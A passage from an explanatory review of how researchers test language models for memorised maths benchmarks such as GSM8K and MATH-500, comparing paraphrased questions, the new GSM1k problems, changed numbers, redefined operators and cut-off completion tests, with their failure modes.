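Taken literally, the rewrite's first request has a different answer. The equations have a solution for every value of *a*, but *x* equals 2 only when *a* is 26/3, so a careful model might reply that it depends on *a*. The rewrite still asks for *a*, though, which probably makes the intended answer clear.

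Xu and colleagues measured how well models predict the solution, which the change could also affect. The reworded solution still begins by substituting *x* = 2. This step follows less naturally from a question that asks the solver to check the fact than from one that states it, so the solution may be harder to predict for every model, including a clean one.

A rewrite can also lose a condition. In one of Zhou and colleagues' GSM8K examples, Howie buys two cupcakes each for himself, his teacher and 25 classmates, so he needs 54. The paraphrase says only that everyone should get "an equal amount". GPT-3.5's solve rate fell from 80% to 25%, and its most common answer became 27, which is a sensible answer to the new text. The paraphrase created a different problem, although Zhou and colleagues list it as one that made the original harder.

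Other rewrites remove an ambiguity in the original. In one problem, Jenna has four roommates, and they split a monthly electricity bill of $100 equally. The task is to find what each roommate pays in a year. The answer key gives $240, because five people share the bill, but GPT-3.5 usually divided by four and got $300. In the paraphrase, Jenna "shares an apartment with 4 other people", which makes it clearer that she pays too. The solve rate rose from 15% to 95%.

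A more standard style can have a similar effect. A question from AQuA, another set of maths problems, begins "Assistants are needed to prepare for preparation" and asks how many helpers a kitchen needs to bake 20 large and 700 small cakes. When GPT-3.5 rewrote it as a single ordinary question with the same quantities, the solve rate rose from 20% to 80%. If a model had memorised the clumsy original, such a rewrite could hide the memorisation by making the problem easy to solve.

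One rewrite among Han and colleagues' examples gives away the method but omits a condition needed to solve the problem. The original asks how much pure water will turn 30 ounces of a 30% acid solution into a 20% solution. The step-by-step rewrite tells the solver to calculate the amount of acid, set up an equation with an unknown *x* and solve it, but leaves out the 20% target. In another version, "pure water" becomes "pure liquid", which could mean pure acid.

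### How often rewrites are faulty

Human readers in Faghih and colleagues' study disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs and 5.4% of the MATH-500 pairs, compared with 3.1% and 2.0% for the two factual sets. Maths problems are probably harder to reword safely because nearly every number and condition affects the answer.

The GSM8K rate is higher than any of the 13 models' losses on that benchmark, so faulty paraphrases could explain much of those losses. However, some of the doubtful paraphrases will have kept the right answer.

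Other teams found broadly similar rates. Readers rejected 9% to 11% of the rewrites in the PaCoST study, and Zhu and colleagues found that the answer had changed in 3.9% of the GSM8K rewrites they checked. The rates are not strictly comparable, because a rewrite can change a question's meaning without changing its answer.

Han and colleagues report that a person and GPT-4.1-mini agreed on the logical consistency of 94% of 200 paraphrases. The two judges could agree that a paraphrase was faulty, so this does not mean that 94% of the paraphrases were sound.

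### Checking the paraphrases

Using several paraphrases per question limits the effect of any one bad paraphrase, but eight paraphrases need at least eight times as many answers as one. If researchers take a majority vote over answers to eight paraphrases, a fair comparison also requires a majority vote over the same number of answers to the original question, as Zhou and colleagues did with 40 answers.

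Using more than one paraphraser would help reveal faults that one of them repeats. In a test by Zhou and colleagues on 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 scored 78% with its own paraphrases and 84% with GPT-4's. Llama 2 scored 61% with its own and 69% with GPT-4's.

Automatic checks of meaning are easy to run, but a strict one discards many paraphrases. When Faghih and colleagues required approval from both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, the average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.4 to 4.4. The remaining paraphrases may be mostly light rewordings, which are less likely to stop a model from recalling a memorised answer. These checks also test whether two questions mean the same thing, not whether they are equally difficult, so the clearer version of the question about Jenna's electricity bill might well pass.

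Human checks are more reliable but slow. Han and colleagues had a person settle cases where GPT-4.1-mini's reasons were unclear. The paraphraser had up to three more attempts to fix a faulty version. If those failed, someone with at least a master's degree in computer science rewrote it by hand. Reading three rewordings of every GSM8K test question would take 66 hours at one minute per rewording.

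Another check is to have a person or a strong model solve both versions without seeing the answer key. The solver would probably answer 27 to the paraphrase about Howie's cupcakes, and the paraphrase would fail because the key says 54. The solver should not be the model under test, and ideally should not have seen the benchmark. A model that recognises the original question might answer 54 from memory, and the faulty paraphrase would pass.

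Solvers also make mistakes. If researchers discard every paraphrase that the solver gets wrong, they will lose some that are sound but difficult. The remaining paraphrases will be too easy, which shrinks the gap and can hide memorisation. Having a person read the paraphrases where the two answers differ is better. This check will still miss paraphrases that add hints or clearer phrasing, because both versions lead to the same answer.

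### Measuring the gap without a leak

Researchers can measure what these checks miss by giving a clean model the same questions in both wordings and subtracting its gap from that of the model under test. The reanalysis that Opoku and Banahene cited included 74 versions of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned under known conditions. After this subtraction, the remaining gap was 18.7 points for models trained on the test set and −1.2 points for models trained only on the training split. A suitable baseline can therefore reveal memorisation on top of sensitivity to wording.

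Hou and colleagues could compare clean and contaminated models built from the same base because they trained both themselves. Outsiders rarely have a clean copy of a commercial model to compare it with, and the same rewording may affect a different clean model differently, as it did with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B. Which original problems are hard also varies between models. Zhou and colleagues found that the rank correlation between GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's solve rates, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.65 on GSM8K and only 0.24 on MATH.

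Opoku and Banahene keep the same model and use its gap on new, private problems as the baseline. Suppose that the benchmark gap lies between *L*₁ and *U*₁ and the gap on the private problems between *L*₂ and *U*₂. Rewording may not affect the two sets equally, so the method allows for a difference of up to *ρ* points. Then

*lowest plausible memorisation effect = L₁ − U₂ − ρ*

*highest plausible memorisation effect = U₁ − L₂ + ρ*

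For example, if the benchmark gap is between 1 and 7 points, the private gap is between −2 and 3, and *ρ* is one point, the memorisation effect could be anywhere from −3 to 10 points. This corrected range includes zero, although the range for the benchmark gap did not. The right value of *ρ* cannot be determined from the data, so Opoku and Banahene show results for several values that they fixed in advance.

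Because of this caution, the method misses most real effects of moderate size. Under Opoku and Banahene's rule for claiming contamination, an audit would detect a true ten-point advantage on the original wording only 5% to 11% of the time. They tested five models on two benchmarks and found no such advantage, but they could rule out an advantage of more than about five points in only four of the ten cases.

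## New problems, changed numbers and cut-off questions

A model that has learned how to solve a leaked problem can often solve a paraphrase of it too, so a test that changes only the wording misses this effect of the leak. Some researchers have therefore written new problems of the same kind, put new numbers into old problems, or kept the words and numbers but changed the arithmetic. Others give the model only the beginning of a question and check whether it can write the rest.

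### GSM1k, a set of new problems

For GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI hired people to write problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took about the same number of steps to solve, then wrote an unrelated problem that took about as many. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make a $24 profit, and the solver has to find the price per share at which he should sell them ($44).

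The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as GSM8K's. The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other people solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded about a third because the answers differed. A quality check removed 44 more. The remaining problems had slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the team dropped another 170 to make the answer sizes similar, which left 1,205.

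People could barely tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K ones. When shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems or 4.07 from GSM8K. That difference could be chance, but GSM1k may well be slightly easier, because discarding problems with disputed answers probably removed some that were merely difficult. If GSM1k is easier, comparing models' scores on the two sets would understate memorisation.

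The team also tested models whose training data predates GSM8K and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. This is weak evidence that the sets are equally hard, since one of the models, GPT-2 XL, solved almost no problems in either set (0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k).

### Which models did worse on the new problems

The team tested every model with two prompts. The standard prompt contains five worked examples from GSM8K's training split. The alternative takes its examples from elsewhere and asks for the answer in a different phrase. The table gives scores with the standard prompt and the drop from GSM8K to GSM1k with each prompt.

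| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop, standard prompt (points) | Drop, alternative prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
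| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

The largest drop with the standard prompt was 8 points, the same as in the version that Zhang and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference. A higher figure of 13% still circulates, partly because Scale has not updated its web summary of their work to match the final version.

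Almost every Phi and Mistral model scored higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k, whatever its size or version. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. A pattern across a family is better evidence than one model's drop, because single results are noisy. The two sets contain different questions, so researchers cannot compare a model's results question by question, and at around 50% accuracy the drop has a standard error of two percentage points.

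The choice of prompt affects the drop about as much as chance does. Llama-3-8B's drop shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3 with the alternative prompt. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL solved only 18.7% of GSM8K with the standard prompt, probably because it gave many answers in the wrong format. With the alternative prompt it solved 76.0% and had the second-largest drop. No single row of the table is enough evidence to accuse a developer.

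New problems remove any help a model gets from remembering the old wording or the old problem. If a paraphrase gap comes from memorisation, the drop on new problems should therefore be at least as large. But Phi-3-mini lost 6.8 points when Zhu and colleagues had every GSM8K question rewritten, and only 4.0 or 0.7 points, depending on the prompt, on the new problems in GSM1k. Chance could explain much of the difference, but harder or faulty rewrites may also have caused part of the 6.8-point drop.

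### Why the leading models barely dropped

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K with the standard prompt. Zhang and colleagues think skill explains this better than clean training data does. They point to Mistral Large, the only Mistral model in which they saw no sign of a drop. It seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

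As with paraphrasing, a high score leaves little room for a drop. Memorising the answers to half of GSM8K would raise GPT-4o's score by only about 3.6 points. The observed drop was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about two points either way, so memorisation on this scale is unlikely. However, the test could easily have missed it if the model had memorised a quarter of the answers.

GSM1k is also less useful for testing newer models. The team kept the problems private at first but promised to release them by June 2025, so the training data of models trained since then may include them.

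### How closely the drop tracks signs of memorisation

If leaked test items caused the drops, GSM8K's text should be more predictable to models with larger drops. Zhang and colleagues measured predictability as the average log-probability per character that each model gave to the test items. Its rank correlation with the drop was 0.36 (p = 0.03). The same number appears in the abstract as *r*², which would imply a stronger correlation. Kendall's tau, another rank measure the team reported, is 0.29, which fits a plain correlation of 0.36 better. If 0.36 is the plain correlation, predictability accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranking by drop.

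Some models do not fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B gave the test items the lowest probability of all the models and its instruction-tuned version gave them the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models, whose training data is public and contains very few GSM8K examples, gave the items high probability, but their scores hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it gave the items fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scores the steps of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about GSM8K's solutions.

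They suggest two other ways a model can overfit to GSM8K without seeing its test split. Developers may collect training problems that resemble the benchmark, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it. Both effects would contribute to a drop in score on new problems, but rewording GSM8K's own questions would probably not reveal either.

### Keeping the wording and changing the numbers

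In *VarBench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024) kept GSM8K's wording but changed its numbers. A language model replaced each number in a question with a named variable, wrote a short Python function to calculate the answer, and suggested a range of values for each variable. For the question about the robe, the model suggested any whole number of blue bolts from 1 to 100. Human checkers restricted this to even numbers so that the number of white bolts, which is half the number of blue bolts, would also be whole.

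The checkers changed about 60% of the ranges and corrected 15% of the functions. They also found seven wrong answers in GSM8K's own key.

A model that repeats a memorised answer will get the question wrong when its numbers change, whichever wording it learned. Changing the numbers can therefore reveal that a model trained on a reworded version of the question, which a paraphrase would miss. The team drew new values five times and averaged the scores. It also tested the same models on paraphrased questions with the original numbers, to allow a comparison. The last column shows the drop on GSM1k with the standard prompt.

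| Model | Original GSM8K (%) | Drop after paraphrasing (points) | Drop with new numbers (points) | Drop on GSM1k (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.8 | 0.4 | 36.4 | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.0 | −0.6 | 36.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 52.0 | 1.1 | 25.8 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.9 | 2.9 | 24.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.1 | not tested | 28.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | not tested | 19.5 | 0.2 |

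Paraphrasing the problems raised the scores of 14 models by an average of only 0.2% of their original value, but changing the numbers cut every model's score by between 24% and 59%. Qian and colleagues conclude that many models have probably trained on GSM8K and that the contamination may involve the meaning of the problems more than their exact wording.

The GSM1k results make memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of the loss. If GPT-4o needed to have seen a problem before, it should have done badly on new problems, but it lost 0.2 points on those and 19.5 on old problems with new numbers. Remembering the original numbers might confuse a model, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct calculates with the new numbers in both wrong answers that Qian and colleagues print.

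The new sums are harder. In one original question, Marisa gets $5 a day, spends $1 on lollipops and saves the rest, so she has $20 after five days. In the changed version, each day she gets $68, buys five lollipops at $0.52 each and saves the rest, so she has $4,970.40 after 76 days. In another question, the price of two $30 shirts at 40% off becomes the price of 52 shirts at $13 each and 59% off. Llama-3-8B-Instruct set up the calculation correctly but got 0.59 × 676 wrong.

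Keeping the numbers closer to the originals helps, but even small shifts can matter. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) also fills GSM8K templates with new values, chosen from ranges near the original ones. The new problems still had more three-digit answers and fewer short ones. *GSM-Symbolic* checked the equations in the models' solutions and concluded that the new numbers were not in a range where the models calculate badly.

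*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) disputes this. Of the eight models it analysed, four were less accurate on questions with larger numbers under the standard prompt. After a correction for number size, the new versions no longer had a significant effect on accuracy for three of those four models and one other. When models were asked to write code, large numbers no longer had a significant effect, presumably because a computer then did the arithmetic.

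Changing the numbers also fails to detect a model that has learned the method for a leaked problem. The model can apply that method to any values, so its score on the changed version will be as inflated as its score on the original.

### Keeping the numbers and redefining the operators

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a version of GSM8K that keeps the original problems and numbers but gives +, −, × and / new meanings. Each problem has its own set of definitions, stated in the prompt. Each definition is a simple formula in the operator's two inputs. For example, *a* + *b* might mean the ordinary sum minus 2.

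Suppose *a* + *b* has this meaning in the problem about Natalia's clips, and *a* / *b* means *a* minus *b*. Her May sales are then 48 − 2 = 46 clips, and the total is 48 + 46 − 2 = 92. The steps are the same as in the original problem, but a model that repeats the memorised answer, 72, is wrong.

On problems with redefined operators, four small models given two worked examples got between 11% and 29% right. Even after the team trained them on such problems with its best method, the strongest reached only 44%. The drop could have happened without memorisation, because the model has to ignore the usual meaning of a plus sign, look up a different rule for each step and apply it correctly. That would be difficult even for a model that had never seen GSM8K. The team did not test redefined operators on newly written problems, which would have shown how difficult.

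The wrong answers are more informative than the scores. Senatorov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write out the steps as a graph and then state its own answer. A program executed the graphs with the new definitions and got the right answer 44.3% of the time. The model's stated answers were right only 0.2% of the time, but 42.0% of them matched the original GSM8K answers. The team concludes that the model was still giving memorised answers.

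The experiment does not exclude a simpler explanation. The model may have ignored the definitions and worked out its own graph with ordinary arithmetic. It would then give the original answer about as often as its graph was correct, which is what the two similar percentages suggest. On iGSM, a set of computer-generated problems with ordinary arithmetic, the same kind of training gave 67.9% for executed graphs and 67.6% for stated answers, so the model can evidently calculate an answer from a graph. Redefining the operators in new problems would help to distinguish this explanation from memorisation. If the model still gave the ordinary answers, memory could not be the reason.

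The team has separate evidence that Qwen3-4B had seen GSM8K. It used a test called CoDeC, which places another item from the same benchmark before each question. The added item normally makes the question easier for a model to predict, but it can disrupt a memorised one. With CoDeC, 28.2% of GSM8K items became harder for Qwen3-4B to predict, compared with 1.3% for Pythia-1.4B, which was trained on data collected before GSM8K came out.

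### Finishing a question from its first part

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether models had memorised the questions themselves. They gave a model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a question as plain text, let it continue with its most likely tokens, and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly. This test is usually much stricter than n-gram accuracy, which requires only the next few tokens to match.

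For example, one MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Given only these words, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question with the original condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question about divisors. The opening words fit many problems, so mathematical skill alone cannot explain Qwen's continuation.

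The table shows how often models reproduced the rest of a question exactly when given its first 60%. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 problems a year. The LiveMathBench set has 100 problems released in May 2025.

| Model | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveMathBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
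| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AIME 2025 and this LiveMathBench set are newer than the Qwen2.5 models, and neither Qwen2.5 model completed any of their questions. Llama completed only 3.8% of the MATH-500 questions, so they are not easy to guess. Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised many MATH-500 questions, which agrees with the 2024 results for older Qwen models on MATH's test split.

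Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the correct answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2% of MATH-500 correctly when given the whole question, 53.6% when given the first 60%, and 41.2% when given the first 40%. On AIME 2024, it answered four out of 30 questions correctly when given either the whole question or only the first 40%. On LiveMathBench, it answered 2% correctly when given the first 60%.

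These figures do not measure how much memorisation inflated the 72.2%, because the model might be able to solve many of the same problems without remembering them. A cut-off test can detect memorisation even then, which is its main advantage over comparing accuracy on two wordings.

Wu and colleagues started from a puzzle about reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for its answers during training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, while Llama did not. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady gains. The team concludes that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

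Much of the model's improvement on MATH-500 came from getting used to the official chat format. Before the extra training, it scored 50.6% with that format and 72.2% without it. Long sums are also a different task from competition problems. The cut-off results are therefore better evidence of memorisation than the reinforcement-learning results.

### False alarms and missed leaks

Anand's study of guessable endings, published in November 2026, tested this cut-off method. The models should not have known the AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, although similar versions of several 2025 problems had been online before the contest. With exact matching, these problems produced false positives only when the models were given 80% of each question, and the models then completed 8.6% of them. Wu and colleagues' results show the same weakness. Given 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed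 five of the 30 and Llama-3.1-8B completed three.

The 54.6% result on MATH-500 is still valid because it used a 60% cut and exact matching. Short endings cannot explain all of it. About 36% of MATH-500 questions have eight words or fewer left after that cut, so even if Qwen2.5-Math-7B had guessed every one of those, more than 90 of its exact completions must have been longer.

Looser matching is less reliable. When Anand accepted any ending with a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appeared to have memorised 22.6% of MATH-500 at a 60% cut, but also 6.7% of the AIME problems. Many of the matches were questions that other companies' models could also finish. Anand therefore counted a match only if models from other families had a median score below 0.5 on the same question. This left 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.6% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The correction would also remove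 questions that most of the models had memorised, so it may understate a widespread leak.

A low completion rate can also be misleading. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B completed only 2.6% of the questions, although it is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completed 54.6%. The extra training may have erased the memorised text, or only made the model less likely to continue a question word for word. In either case, the model could still benefit from the leaked solutions. Anand says this result is consistent with a missed leak but does not prove one.

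The Qwen3 results support the same conclusion. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of MATH-500 questions exactly, and the chat model, Qwen3-14B, completed 7.4%. Given only the first 60% of each question, the chat model still answered 24.8% correctly. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses or come from questions whose ending is obvious, but the 7.4% exact-match rate alone would suggest that little had leaked.

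Anand recommends cutting each question no later than 60% of the way through, requiring exact matches and at least 15 remaining words, and running the same test on newer problems and other model families. Even then, the test only checks for one particular wording. In He and colleagues' experiment, rewording the questions stopped most completions, so a model trained on paraphrases could easily pass.

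### The tests compared

No row of the table covers every kind of leak, and only the cut-off test works without comparing two scores.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | What a drop can mean | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased questions | Wording | Numbers, steps and answer | Memorised wording, sensitivity to phrasing, or faulty or harder rewrites | Reworded leaks, and any benefit that carries over to new wording |
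| New problems (GSM1k) | The whole problem | Style, approximate number of steps and size of answers | Memorised problems, training aimed at the benchmark, or unequal difficulty | Small effects, and memorisation in models that solve nearly everything |
| Changed numbers | Numbers and answer | Wording and steps | Memorised answers or harder arithmetic | Memorised methods, which work with any numbers |
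| Redefined operators | Meaning of the operators, and answer | Problem text, numbers and order of steps | Memorised answers, ignored definitions or a harder task | Memorised steps, which still apply |
| Cut-off questions | The end of the question is missing | Wording of the part shown | No drop is needed: a high completion rate can mean memorised text or predictable endings | Reworded leaks, and memorised text that later training has hidden |
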